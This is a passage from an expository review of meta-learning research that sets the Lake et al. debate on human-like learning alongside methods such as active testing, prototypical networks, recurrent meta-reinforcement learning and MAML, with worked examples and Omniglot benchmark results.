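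Lake and his co-authors argued that learning to learn works best when the learner already has the right kinds of representation, whereas Botvinick and colleagues saw it as a way for a machine to acquire prior knowledge that a designer would otherwise have to supply.

Steven Hansen, James McClelland and two colleagues went further in a separate commentary. They saw no need to build in knowledge of particular subjects, or even compositional representations. They wrote that evolution might explain some of what people know from birth, but could hardly explain their knowledge of writing systems, which are a recent invention. They also argued that searching through combinations of parts works for a narrow problem such as handwriting, but that broader problems soon have too many combinations to search.

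Hansen and colleagues agreed that a network trained from scratch on each new game does not learn as people do, and they proposed richer experience as the remedy. A person learning chess practises many related tasks, including predicting an opponent's moves, explaining positions and following a teacher's comments. One game therefore provides much more feedback than its final result, and the learner has to find ways of thinking about chess that suit all these tasks. They gave the example of a translation network that trained on several language pairs and could then translate between pairs it had not trained on.

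Hansen and colleagues also doubted that the meta-learning research of the time used the right tasks, because researchers typically gave a network thousands of exercises in learning a new category from one example, and people rarely encounter such exercises. They suggested training on common cultural tasks, such as following written instructions, using a teacher's comments or explaining one's own behaviour convincingly.

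Elizabeth Spelke, who studies infants' knowledge, and Joseph Blass took the opposite side and recommended that AI systems begin with the core knowledge that people have from birth. Other commentators thought the list of ingredients was incomplete, and several pointed to learning from other people. Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert noted that children differ from chimpanzees mainly in social knowledge, and suggested that people's talent for learning from others might help explain how they learn to learn. Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner argued that people transfer knowledge mainly by analogy, and cited a program that learned a new game faster after learning an analogous one. Analogy may well be important, but most of Gick and Holyoak's students missed a useful analogy until they got a hint.

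In their reply, Lake and colleagues called machines that learn for themselves a valuable goal, though perhaps a different one from building machines that learn like people. Children learn without an engineer to adjust them, but they may be born with mechanisms as elaborate as anything an engineer would design. Lake and colleagues thought ordinary training in a fairly generic network was unlikely to produce real intuitive physics, intuitive psychology or compositionality. DeepMind's networks had less built into them, they added, and were still far from matching people on new characters and games. They also pointed out that AlphaGo had a good deal of knowledge about Go built into it, such as how many stones a move would capture.

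Lake and colleagues preferred to find out which kinds of knowledge make a learner powerful before studying how a machine might acquire them. They conceded that their paper had largely left out learning from other people.

Neither side had decisive evidence in 2017. The failures of the networks of the time could not settle the matter, because hardly anyone had trained a network on as many varied tasks as Hansen and colleagues had in mind.

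### Later positions

By 2024, Lake was arguing that practice could achieve much of what he and his co-authors had thought would require better representations. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks often lacked human abilities because nobody had trained them to have them. For example, when a network learns several tasks in order, ordinary training scores it only on the current one, so it isn't penalized for forgetting the others.

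The remedy is to make remembering earlier tasks part of the training objective. The network practises on many short series of tasks and is scored at the end of each series on the earlier tasks as well as the latest one. Networks trained this way learned not to forget earlier tasks. Similar practice helped networks learn from a few examples and combine familiar words in new ways. None of this required changes to the basic designs that AI researchers were already using.

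Cognitive scientists have long argued that the mind must work as a symbolic system, which builds complex expressions from simpler ones according to rules, as grammar and programming languages do. Their evidence is that people combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn quickly. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern neural networks now do these things too, so these abilities are no longer good evidence for symbols in the mind. In one study they cite, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

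This weakens the 2016 condition, at least for compositionality. Lake and his co-authors had thought that a network might need compositional representations before it could benefit fully from many tasks, but Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that become more compositional by training on many tasks. They consider it possible that some of these networks develop a form of symbolic processing. They also note that the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which follow symbolic rules. Compositional structure may therefore still be necessary, but a network can learn it from its training material instead of having a designer build it in. Griffiths and colleagues say much less about causal models, so that part of the condition is largely unchanged.

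Tenenbaum's position in 2024 was closer to the original one. In a paper he coauthored, Collins and colleagues argue that designers who want to build AI that people can think with should give it explicit models of the world and of the person it is helping, because abilities that emerge from training for other purposes may be brittle. Thomas Griffiths is an author of both this paper and the one on symbols, and the two are compatible, since one concerns how to build dependable systems and the other how to interpret evidence about the mind. Still, two of the 2016 paper's authors have since emphasized different things.

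The argument that people learn more from less has held up better. According to Griffiths and colleagues, people learn their language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Models trained on amounts closer to a child's have much weaker language skills.

Irie and Lake list other limits of learning by practice. A network that has practised one sort of problem will probably not transfer the skill to very different ones, and researchers usually have to design the practice tasks by hand. Children may get similar practice from everyday life, where they often have to learn a new word quickly and use it straight away. Irie and Lake say this is only a possibility, and they know of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kinds and amount of experience a child has.

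## How meta-learning methods reuse earlier tasks

Programs that learn to learn long predate Lake and colleagues' case for them. In a diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it and improving its strategies for solving it. He drew mainly on evolution but also made a connection to the child psychologist Jean Piaget. The thesis includes a simple programming language that could extend itself, but Schmidhuber conceded that the computers of the time were too weak for the idea to work properly.

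Other early researchers wanted a learning rule that a brain could plausibly follow. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991), Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier wrote the rule for strengthening or weakening a connection between two neurons as a formula with adjustable numbers. They then searched for numbers that would let a network learn difficult tasks.

In *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, Sebastian Thrun (1995) tested several methods on a stream of object-recognition tasks. The methods that transferred knowledge between tasks were consistently more accurate and needed less training data. In *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun observes that people often generalise correctly from a single example because they use what they learned in earlier tasks.

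Researchers were therefore comparing machines with people long before 2016, and Lake and colleagues gave them a newer and fuller account to cite. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, describe that account as a direct challenge to the methods of the time. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, call quick learning a hallmark of human intelligence in their first sentence. Shu, Xu and Meng (2018), in *Small Sample Learning in Big Data Era*, say the main motivation for methods that learn from few examples is to imitate human learning. They also list practical reasons, such as the cost of labelling data and the scarcity of rare disease cases. The human comparison helps explain why researchers want machines to learn quickly, but the designs come mostly from statistics and optimisation.

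### What machines carry from task to task

Vanschoren's survey sorts meta-learning methods by what they carry over from earlier tasks: records of results, descriptions of the tasks, or trained models. Each corresponds roughly to one claim about people in the survey's opening passage.

| Claim about people | Kind of method | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| They reuse approaches that worked before | Learning from past results | Rankings and good settings |
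| They try first what experience suggests is worth trying | Learning from descriptions of tasks | Predictions of what will suit a task |
| They start from skills learned in related tasks | Reusing trained models | The weights of a network |

Vanschoren does not draw these parallels, and they are loose. A ranking of past results, for example, also determines what a system tries first. No kind of method corresponds to the claim that every new skill makes the next one easier.

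### Learning from past results

Training a machine-learning system requires choosing an algorithm and its settings, together called a configuration. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It is considering a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), a linear model and a neural network, and it has records of their accuracy on four earlier tasks.

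| Configuration | Spam | Card fraud | Loans | Heart disease | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95% (1st) | 92% (1st) | 74% (2nd) | 81% (2nd) | 1.5 |
| Linear model | 88% (3rd) | 85% (3rd) | 77% (1st) | 84% (1st) | 2.0 |
| Neural network | 93% (2nd) | 90% (2nd) | 70% (3rd) | 76% (3rd) | 2.5 |

The simplest method is to try the candidates in order of their average rank on earlier tasks until time runs out. Ranks are easier to combine than accuracies, because an accuracy of 80% may be excellent on one task and poor on another.

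A method called active testing also uses the results on the new task as they come in. The hospital starts with the random forest, which gets 79%. On the earlier tasks, the linear model trailed the forest by 2 points on average and the neural network trailed it by about 3, so the hospital tries the linear model next and gets 83%. This 4-point lead suggests that the new task is like loans and heart disease, where the linear model beat the forest by 3 points, and unlike spam and fraud, where it lost by 7. On loans and heart disease, the neural network was 7 and 8 points behind the linear model, so the hospital can probably skip it. Skipping configurations this way saves much more testing when there are thousands of them than when there are three.

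Probst and colleagues used about 500,000 results from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments, covering 6 algorithms on 38 datasets. They found default settings that worked well across the datasets, then measured how much further tuning could improve on them. Other researchers use records of past experiments to exclude settings that did badly on similar tasks, or to stop training a configuration early when its progress resembles that of past failures. Vanschoren reports that rankings that account for training time lead to nearly optimal models much faster.

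These systems learn which method to use, but they still train that method from scratch on each new task. A random forest trained on the hospital's patients contains no knowledge of spam or loans. The closest human parallel is a card player who has found that playing practice hands works better than reading rulebooks. The player can use the same approach for bridge, but still has to learn the game from the beginning.

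Active testing can only recommend configurations that someone has already tried on many earlier tasks, so it will miss a better one that is not in the records. Similarly, many people solving Luchins's water-jar puzzles kept using a method that had worked on earlier puzzles and missed a simpler one.

### Describing a task before trying anything

A system can also judge how similar two tasks are before training its main model, by comparing measurable properties of the tasks called meta-features. Some are counts, such as the number of examples, categories and missing values. Others are statistics, such as how strongly the measurements are correlated. A third type is the accuracy of a simple, fast learning algorithm on the task, which gives a rough idea of how hard the task is.

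Each task becomes a list of numbers, and the system can calculate the distance between any two. The numbers first need a common scale, or a difference between 5,000 and 50,000 examples would swamp a difference between 2% and 30% missing values. Feurer and colleagues described tasks by 46 such properties and began each search with the configurations that had done best on the most similar earlier tasks. Their system auto-sklearn, which chooses and tunes machine-learning methods automatically, used the same approach.

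Other systems train a second model that uses a task's meta-features to predict how accurate a configuration will be, how long it will take to train, or whether it is worth tuning.

Vanschoren compares starting from similar tasks to the way human experts look for a good model. The comparison is close, but it concerns trained professionals choosing between algorithms, so it is not evidence about how a child learns a new word or game.

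Descriptions of tasks also seem to be a weaker guide than trials. Versions of active testing that used meta-features did no better than versions that compared results alone. Vanschoren concludes that gathering new results on the task is ultimately more effective, because each result improves the estimate of which earlier tasks are similar. The most useful meta-features also vary between applications.

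### Reusing trained models

A whist player who learns bridge already has some of the necessary skills and some ideas about how to learn. Similarly, a machine can reuse a model trained on an earlier task. Vanschoren writes that ordinary transfer learning from a large dataset such as ImageNet works exceptionally well for many image tasks, but not when the new task is too different. Meta-learning tries to make a network good at transfer by training it on many small tasks like those it will face later.

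Such networks use a new task's examples in different ways. Prototypical networks average them, recurrent networks store information about them in their activity, and model-agnostic meta-learning uses them to adjust the weights.

### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed a method for recognising new categories from a handful of pictures each. A network *f* turns each picture into a point in space. The point for a whole category, its prototype, is the average of the points for its examples. The closer a new picture lies to a category's prototype, the more probable that category is:

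$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(f(x),\,c_j)}}.$$

Here *S_k* is the set of examples of category *k*, *c_k* is its prototype, and *d* is the squared distance between two points.

Suppose the categories are two unfamiliar letters, with two examples each. The network puts the first letter's examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the prototype is (1, 0). It puts the second letter's examples at (4, 2) and (4, 4), so the prototype is (4, 3). A new drawing lands at (2, 1.5). Its squared distances from the prototypes are 3.25 and 6.25, so the probability that it is the first letter is

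$$\frac{e^{-3.25}}{e^{-3.25} + e^{-6.25}} \approx 0.95.$$

The network's weights stay fixed during this calculation. All the learning across tasks happens beforehand, in rounds called episodes that imitate the test. Each episode uses some randomly chosen training categories. A few examples of each category are used to make its prototype, and the network classifies other examples of the same categories. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. Over many episodes, the network learns to put pictures of the same category close together, and this can also work for categories it has never seen.

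Snell and colleagues found that it helps to make training harder than the test by including more categories in each episode. To prepare a network to choose between 5 new categories, they trained it on 20 or more at a time. They suggest that this forces the network to make finer distinctions. But it was usually best to keep the number of examples per category the same in training and testing.

The method's strong inductive bias is that every category forms a single cluster around one point. Snell and colleagues chose it because a more flexible learner would overfit to a few examples. The bias partly resembles the toddlers' shape bias, since the network has learned which differences matter before it sees the first example of a new category. But the method treats all categories as equally spread out around their prototypes, whereas Kemp and colleagues' model learned how much variation to expect.

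*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that prototypical networks save computation compared with matching networks, an earlier approach that compared each new picture with every stored example. It adds that prototypical networks are hard to use when nobody supplies the right answers. They could help a machine recognise playing cards, for example, but not learn bridge by trial and error. They also cannot draw a new example of a letter, which Lake and colleagues regard as part of knowing the letter.

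### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and keeps an internal state from step to step. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used this state to store what the network has learned about a task. They begin by observing that a person who says "I have experience in…" probably learns the task at hand better than a beginner.

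Each of their tasks was an unknown function, such as a quadratic formula with six randomly chosen coefficients. At step *j*, the network received a new input *x_j* and had to predict the function's value *y_j*. It also received the correct value for the *previous* input:

$$h_j = g_w(h_{j-1},\, x_j,\, y_{j-1}), \qquad \hat{y}_j = o_w(h_j).$$

The internal state *h* changes at every step, while the weights *w* change only in the slow loop. At each step the network received the previous answer, because it could have copied the current one. It could learn from the difference between the previous answer and its last prediction. Training penalised errors at every step, so the best way to reduce the total error was to work out each new function as quickly as possible.

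After training on 128 quadratic functions, the network could approximate a new one after about 35 examples. Someone who knew that the function was quadratic could find its six coefficients from only six exact examples. The slow loop also needed 25,000 passes through the training data to make this fast learning possible.

The length of the practice tasks affected how the network learned. With another type of function, it learned in about 10 examples after practising on sequences of 64, and in about 50 after practising on sequences of 1,000. The slower learner was more accurate in the end. Hochreiter and colleagues had not chosen either learning method directly, but they could influence the method by changing the tasks.

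In 2016 two groups extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. One was Wang and colleagues, and the other was Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²*. A typical task is a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The player has a fixed number of pulls and must divide them between finding the best machine and using it.

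The network receives its last action and the resulting reward. Its internal state carries over from pull to pull but is cleared before each new task. The slow loop looks for the weights that bring the highest total reward over a whole task, averaged over the family of tasks 𝒟:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Here *m* is one set of machines, *T* is the number of pulls and *r_t* is the reward from pull *t*. An early pull that brings no reward can still raise the total if it helps the network identify the best machine. The network can therefore learn to explore, although the balance between exploring and exploiting is only implicit in this objective, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

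Duan and colleagues compared their network with strategies that mathematicians had designed for this problem, including the Gittins index, which is the best possible strategy under certain assumptions. These are some of the average total rewards:

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
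| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did about as well as the Gittins index on smaller problems but worse on the largest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to copy the index's choices, and it then matched that strategy. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the slow loop had not found it.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 tasks, each with two slot machines and 100 pulls, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new tasks. It did better than two standard strategies and worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance, as expected if the learning takes place in the network's activity.

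They also studied pairs of machines whose chances of paying out add up to 1. Suppose one machine pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player's first pull wins nothing. The other machine then has a 90% chance of being the better one. Standard strategies miss this because they treat the machines as unrelated, but a network that has practised with linked machines can learn to use the connection. Harlow's problems are an extreme case, in which one object always brings a reward and the other never does.

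### Model-agnostic meta-learning

A network can also learn in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, but start with better weights. Finn and colleagues call their version of this idea model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network. The gradient describes how the error changes with each weight, and each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

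MAML looks for starting weights θ from which one or a few steps on a new task will do the most good. With one step of size α, the scheme is

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

The formula on the left is the fast loop, which adjusts the weights for task *i*. The formula on the right is the slow loop, which scores the start by the errors that remain *after* the adjustment. In practice, training repeats four steps:

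1. Choose some tasks at random.
2. For each task, take one step from the common start, using a few examples.
3. Measure the error of the adjusted weights on fresh examples of that task.
4. Move the common start in the direction that reduces the sum of these errors, and discard the adjusted weights.

A model with a single weight *x* is enough to show what this does. Suppose that there are two tasks, each with an error of

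$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-c)^2,$$

where *c* is the best value of *x* and *h* describes how steeply the error rises on either side of it. Task A has *h* = 1 and *c* = 0. Task B has *h* = 3 and *c* = 10. The step size is 0.3.

One step removes a share 0.3*h* of the distance between *x* and *c*. On task A it removes 30%, leaving 0.7 of the distance. On task B it removes 90%, leaving 0.1. The total error after the step is therefore

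$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7x)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(0.1(x-10)\big)^2 = 0.245x^2 + 0.015(x-10)^2.$$

This is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$0.49x + 0.03(x-10) = 0, \qquad x = \frac{0.3}{0.52} \approx 0.58.$$

Ordinary training on both tasks together would instead minimise the total error before any step. The slope of this total is zero where *x* + 3(*x* − 10) = 0, so *x* = 7.5.

| Start | Total error before the step | Error on A after it | Error on B after it | Total error after it |
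|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (pooled training) | 37.5 | 13.8 | 0.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.58 (MAML) | 133.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The MAML start is much worse than the pooled one before any learning, but about ten times better after a single step. It lies close to the answer for task A because the model learns slowly on that task and can cover most of the distance to task B's answer in one step. Unlike this illustration, the full method adjusts the model on some examples and scores it on others. That rewards a start from which a network generalises, rather than one from which it only fits a few examples.

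The advantage depends on how much the model can learn on the new task. If it could take ten steps instead of one, it would get from 7.5 to about 0.2 on task A, with an error of about 0.02, and its starting point would hardly matter. Griffiths argues more generally that tuning a learner in this way makes sense only if each task has limited data.

It also depends on the new task being like the old ones. Suppose a third task has *h* = 1 and *c* = 10, so its answer is the same as task B's but the model learns it as slowly as task A. After one step, the error is about 21.7 from the MAML start and 1.5 from the pooled start.

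MAML can require a lot of computation. To find how a change in the start affects the error after the step, the slow loop has to account for how the step itself changes, which means taking the gradient of a gradient. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that ignores this effect to reduce the computation. In the example with two tasks, this version would settle on a start of 3, with a total error of about 2.9 after the step, which is worse than MAML's 1.4 but far better than 13.9. A related method called Reptile trains on one task for several steps, then moves the start part of the way towards where that training ended.

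MAML resembles human learning in that experience with earlier tasks prepares the learner for a new one, but it is less clear what kind of human experience this corresponds to. Griffiths compares the slow loop to evolution, and Wang mentions a proposal relating MAML to the Baldwin effect. On this view, MAML is closer to a model of evolution than of a person acquiring one skill after another.

### A starting point as a prior

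MAML is also linked to the theory of human learning, because its starting weights can act as a Bayesian prior. A few steps of gradient descent usually reach a compromise between the starting weights and the new data, much as Bayes' rule combines a prior with data. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that the two compromises are the same for a linear model with squared errors. In that case, the adjusted weights are the most probable ones given the data and a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights.

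In the insect example from Binz and colleagues, species average about 10 cm, three specimens of a new one measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, and Bayes' rule predicts 13.8 cm for the next. Suppose a model starts from a guess of 10 cm and measures its error by adding up the squared distances to the specimens, each divided by twice the variance within a species (2 × 2² = 8). The slope of this error at 10 is

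$$\frac{(10-16)+(10-12)+(10-15)}{4} = -3.25.$$

One step of size 1.16 moves the guess to 10 + 1.16 × 3.25, or about 13.8 cm, which is the Bayesian answer. If the model were trained on many species with three specimens each, MAML's slow loop would also learn that 10 cm is the best starting guess.

For a model with one weight, the variance of the implied prior after *k* steps is

$$q = \frac{(1-\alpha h)^{-k} - 1}{h}.$$

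With three specimens, *h* is 3/4, and one step of size 1.16 implies a variance of about 9, which matches the correct standard deviation of 3 cm between species. With one specimen, *h* is 1/4, and the same step size implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 cm. After a single specimen of 16 cm, the prediction would then be 11.7 cm, while Bayes' rule gives 14.2 cm. A true prior does not depend on how much data arrives later, so MAML with a fixed step size matches the ideal Bayesian learner only under particular conditions.

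Taking larger steps or more of them widens the implied prior, so the starting point has less influence on the result. Kemp and colleagues' marble model learned from experience how much weight to give the earlier bags, but in basic MAML the researcher sets the step size and the number of steps. The system therefore learns what to expect on average but not how much weight to give that expectation, though Finn and colleagues mention that it could learn the step size too.

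The equivalence is looser for networks with many layers. A few gradient steps still imply some prior, but the adjusted weights need not be the most probable ones overall. MAML also produces a single set of weights for each task and doesn't account for uncertainty about them. Grant and colleagues developed a version that accounts for some of this uncertainty, and it did better on a test of few-shot learning.

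The result connects MAML to the Bayesian models of human learning, but it does not show that people learn by adjusting a starting point.

### Does each new task make the next one easier?

In their standard form, these network methods get better at learning during meta-training but not during testing, so earlier test tasks don't make later ones easier. A prototypical network keeps its weights fixed and makes new prototypes for each task. The recurrent networks of Wang and colleagues also keep their weights fixed, and they clear their internal state before each new task. MAML starts each new task from the same weights, regardless of what it learned in the previous one.

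The simpler methods fit this part of Vanschoren's passage better. A system that ranks configurations can add every new result to its records, so its next recommendation draws on more experience. Vanschoren ends the survey by urging researchers to build systems that improve continuously in this way. However, such a system gets better at choosing a method, whereas the claim about people is that they get better at learning the new skill itself.

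MAML also draws its practice tasks at random and can return to the same ones many times, so it avoids most of the difficulty that Holton and colleagues' participants had when learning a second set of plants disrupted what they had learned about the first. Thrun's stream of tasks was closer to the way people encounter tasks in life.

Vanschoren's survey is inconsistent about why people learn quickly. The opening attributes it to experience with earlier skills, but the section on few-shot learning describes the ability to learn from a few examples as innate. Both statements cite Lake and colleagues, who left open how much of people's prior knowledge is inborn.

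### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Records of past results are still useful in practice. AutoGluon, an open-source package from Amazon that builds prediction models automatically, starts from a fixed list of configurations that did well on about 200 earlier datasets. Ordinary transfer learning, which trains a large pretrained network a little further, is far more common than any of the specialised methods. Researchers still use prototypical networks and MAML, but whether these methods beat plain pretraining depends on the test.

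The recurrent approach has led to the most visible later systems. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces the Adaptive Agent, a DeepMind system that learns new tasks in simulated worlds, back to Duan and colleagues' method. Large language models can also learn from examples in their input without changing their weights.

Frank Hutter and colleagues trained TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, on millions of synthetic datasets. Each dataset is a small practice task in which the network is given some rows with their answers and has to predict the answers for other rows. To handle a real table, such as a hospital's patient records, the trained network takes the labelled rows as input and makes its predictions without any further change to its weights. An improved version, published in 2025, was designed for tables of up to about 10,000 rows.

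This is Hochreiter and colleagues' idea with a different type of network and far more training. The way Hutter and colleagues chose to generate the synthetic tables serves as the prior.

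## Tests on new characters and new image classes

To measure few-shot learning, researchers train a system on some categories and test it on others, so they need a collection with many categories. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 6,000 examples of each digit but only ten digits. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced a collection of 1,623 characters with only 20 drawings of each.

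The Omniglot dataset is named after the website that supplied its 50 alphabets. Some are in everyday use, such as Korean and Hebrew, and others are invented, such as a script from the television series *Futurama*. Online workers copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the researchers recorded the drawing movements as well as the finished pictures. Systems can learn from a background set of 30 alphabets, which contains 964 characters, and are tested on the other 20.

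In the one-shot test, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. In four other tests, the learner has to break a new character into strokes, draw new examples of it, invent another character for an unfamiliar alphabet, or invent one from scratch. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* describes Lake and colleagues' Characters Challenge, which is to build a machine that learns characters as quickly and as richly as people do.

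### A character as a small program

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the same researchers' own system, represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program for a capital T might be to draw a line from left to right, lift the pen, start again somewhere along that line and draw downwards. Running it twice gives two slightly different Ts, because BPL adds small random changes to the pen's path. The probability of a character and one picture of it has three parts:

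$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\,P(\theta \mid \psi)\,P(I \mid \theta).$$

Here *ψ* is the program, *θ* is one drawing and *I* is the resulting picture. The first part describes which characters are plausible, the second how much a drawing may depart from its program, and the third how the pen's path becomes ink.

BPL learns most of this from the background alphabets. The researchers split the recorded drawings wherever the pen paused, which gave about 55,000 short movements, and grouped these into 1,250 basic movements. BPL also learned which movements tend to follow one another, and that people usually start drawing near the top left.

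The model also learned how strokes connect. About half of the strokes after the first begin somewhere along an earlier stroke, 11% begin at the end of one, 5% begin at its start, and 34% begin independently. To estimate typical variability, the researchers fitted programs to 800 background images, refitted them to other drawings of the same characters, and measured how much the strokes changed. The designers decided in advance that characters consist of strokes and that strokes can begin in these four ways, while the model learned the basic movements and the frequencies from experience.

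In the one-shot test, BPL searches for programs that could have produced the example and keeps the five best. It then adjusts each one to fit a candidate picture and calculates how probable the candidate is as another drawing of the same character. If the example is a T, a candidate T with a slanted stem needs only a small adjustment, while an L would need the stem to point the other way, which is extremely unlikely given the variability BPL has learned.

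### The 2015 results

Lake and colleagues compared 40 people with BPL and several other systems:

| Learner | Errors on the one-shot test |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network | 8.0% |
| BPL without learned variability | 11.0% |
| Ordinary image-recognition network | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Simple comparison of the two shapes | 38.8% |

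The ordinary network had first learned to tell the 964 background characters apart. The Siamese network, which judges whether two images show the same character, had trained specifically for one-shot recognition. People may be better than their score suggests, because they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so the results don't show that BPL is better than people.

Tests of damaged versions of BPL are more directly relevant to learning to learn. A version without the learned knowledge of how drawings of the same character vary made more than three times as many errors as the full model. This is good evidence that experience with earlier alphabets helped BPL with new ones.

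In the drawing tests, judges tried to tell the machine's work from people's, so guessing would score about 50%. When BPL and nine people each drew new examples of a character, judges were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 were reliably better than chance. They were right 80% of the time when BPL lacked its learned variability. With the full system, judges who watched films of the characters being drawn were right 59% of the time.

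The average score can hide differences that judges notice. When the characters were invented to suit an unfamiliar alphabet, judges averaged 49% at telling people's characters from the machine's, but 8 of the 35 judges were reliably right and 10 were reliably wrong. About half the judges could therefore tell the two sets apart, though many of those judges mistook the people's characters for the machine's.

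### Five alphabets or thirty

Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so the researchers also trained the systems on five. BPL's error rate was 4.3% with one set of five and 4.0% with another, while the ordinary network's was 24.0% and 22.3%. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* summarizes this as a 23% error rate for the best networks and 4% for people. With thirty alphabets, the networks' error rate was still two to three times that of people.

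The experience of people and BPL is harder to compare precisely than their errors. The researchers estimate that people know the equivalent of at most a few hundred character-like concepts, counting related experience with drawing. But this estimate leaves out people's years of looking at other objects, and BPL benefited from its designers' knowledge of writing.

### Easier versions of the test

Omniglot became popular with meta-learning researchers, many of whom reported error rates of only a few per cent. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) found in *The Omniglot challenge* that much of this apparent progress came from changes to the test. Many researchers asked systems to choose among characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. They also rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted the results as new characters, which brought the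 training set to 4,800 characters.

| Learner | Original test | Original test, five alphabets | Original test, with rotated training characters | Different alphabets, with rotated training characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| MAML | – | – | – | 4.2% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Prototypical networks had error rates from 4% to 30%, depending on the version. The attentive recurrent comparator, a network that compares two images by switching back and forth between them, did better than people had in 2015. But it had trained on rotated characters and on copies that the researchers had stretched, slanted and shifted.

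Lake and colleagues have little objection to distorted copies, which might stand in for what human vision already does. They object more to adding characters, because thirty alphabets are already far more than most people learn.

Researchers made less progress on the other four tests. Networks that drew new examples of a character sometimes varied it too much and sometimes too little, and no one had tried a new system on all five tests. Lake and colleagues concluded that machines were still far from learning characters as people do.

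### Later results on characters

Networks have since beaten the human score on the original one-shot test. *Local Contrast Learning*, a 2018 paper missing from the progress report's table, reported an error rate of 1.1% after training on the 964 background characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) described a network that matches the parts of one image to the parts of another. It had an error rate of 2.5% without any rotated characters.

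They also report a perfect score, but in that test the system could assume that the 20 test images showed 20 different characters, so it could settle doubtful cases by elimination. With five background alphabets and without that assumption, their network had an error rate of 21%. Adding rotated characters reduced this to 4.9%, close to the human rate. The gap that Lake and colleagues found in 2015 has therefore closed for recognition, though with little background training it closed only when researchers added artificial characters.

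In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020), Feinman and Lake tried to cover more of the challenge with one system. Like BPL, it drew characters stroke by stroke, but it used neural networks to learn what strokes look like and how they depend on one another. Its recognition error rate was 5.7%, and it could also split characters into strokes, draw new examples and invent characters from scratch. They did not try to make it invent characters for a given alphabet, and they left a test with human judges for later. Their *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared three designs for inventing characters, and the one with the most explicit compositional structure generalised best.

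Other researchers dropped the background alphabets. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) treats the ink in a single picture as a cloud of points, divides it into about ten clumps, and generates more points around each clump. The system compares two characters by how well their enlarged clouds overlap. Its error rate was 29% when choosing among 20 characters from the same alphabet, compared with 91% for a simple measure of distance. However, Zou and Kurtz tuned two settings on other characters and built in the assumption that a character is made of a few local parts.

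So a learner can get most answers right without learning from other alphabets, but the best systems that do learn from them make far fewer errors. In the drawing tests, however, twenty judges could tell the system's characters from people's only 52% of the time, about as often as with BPL. A machine can produce convincing characters without having learned to learn, so the drawing tests are weaker evidence about learning to learn than they seemed in 2015.

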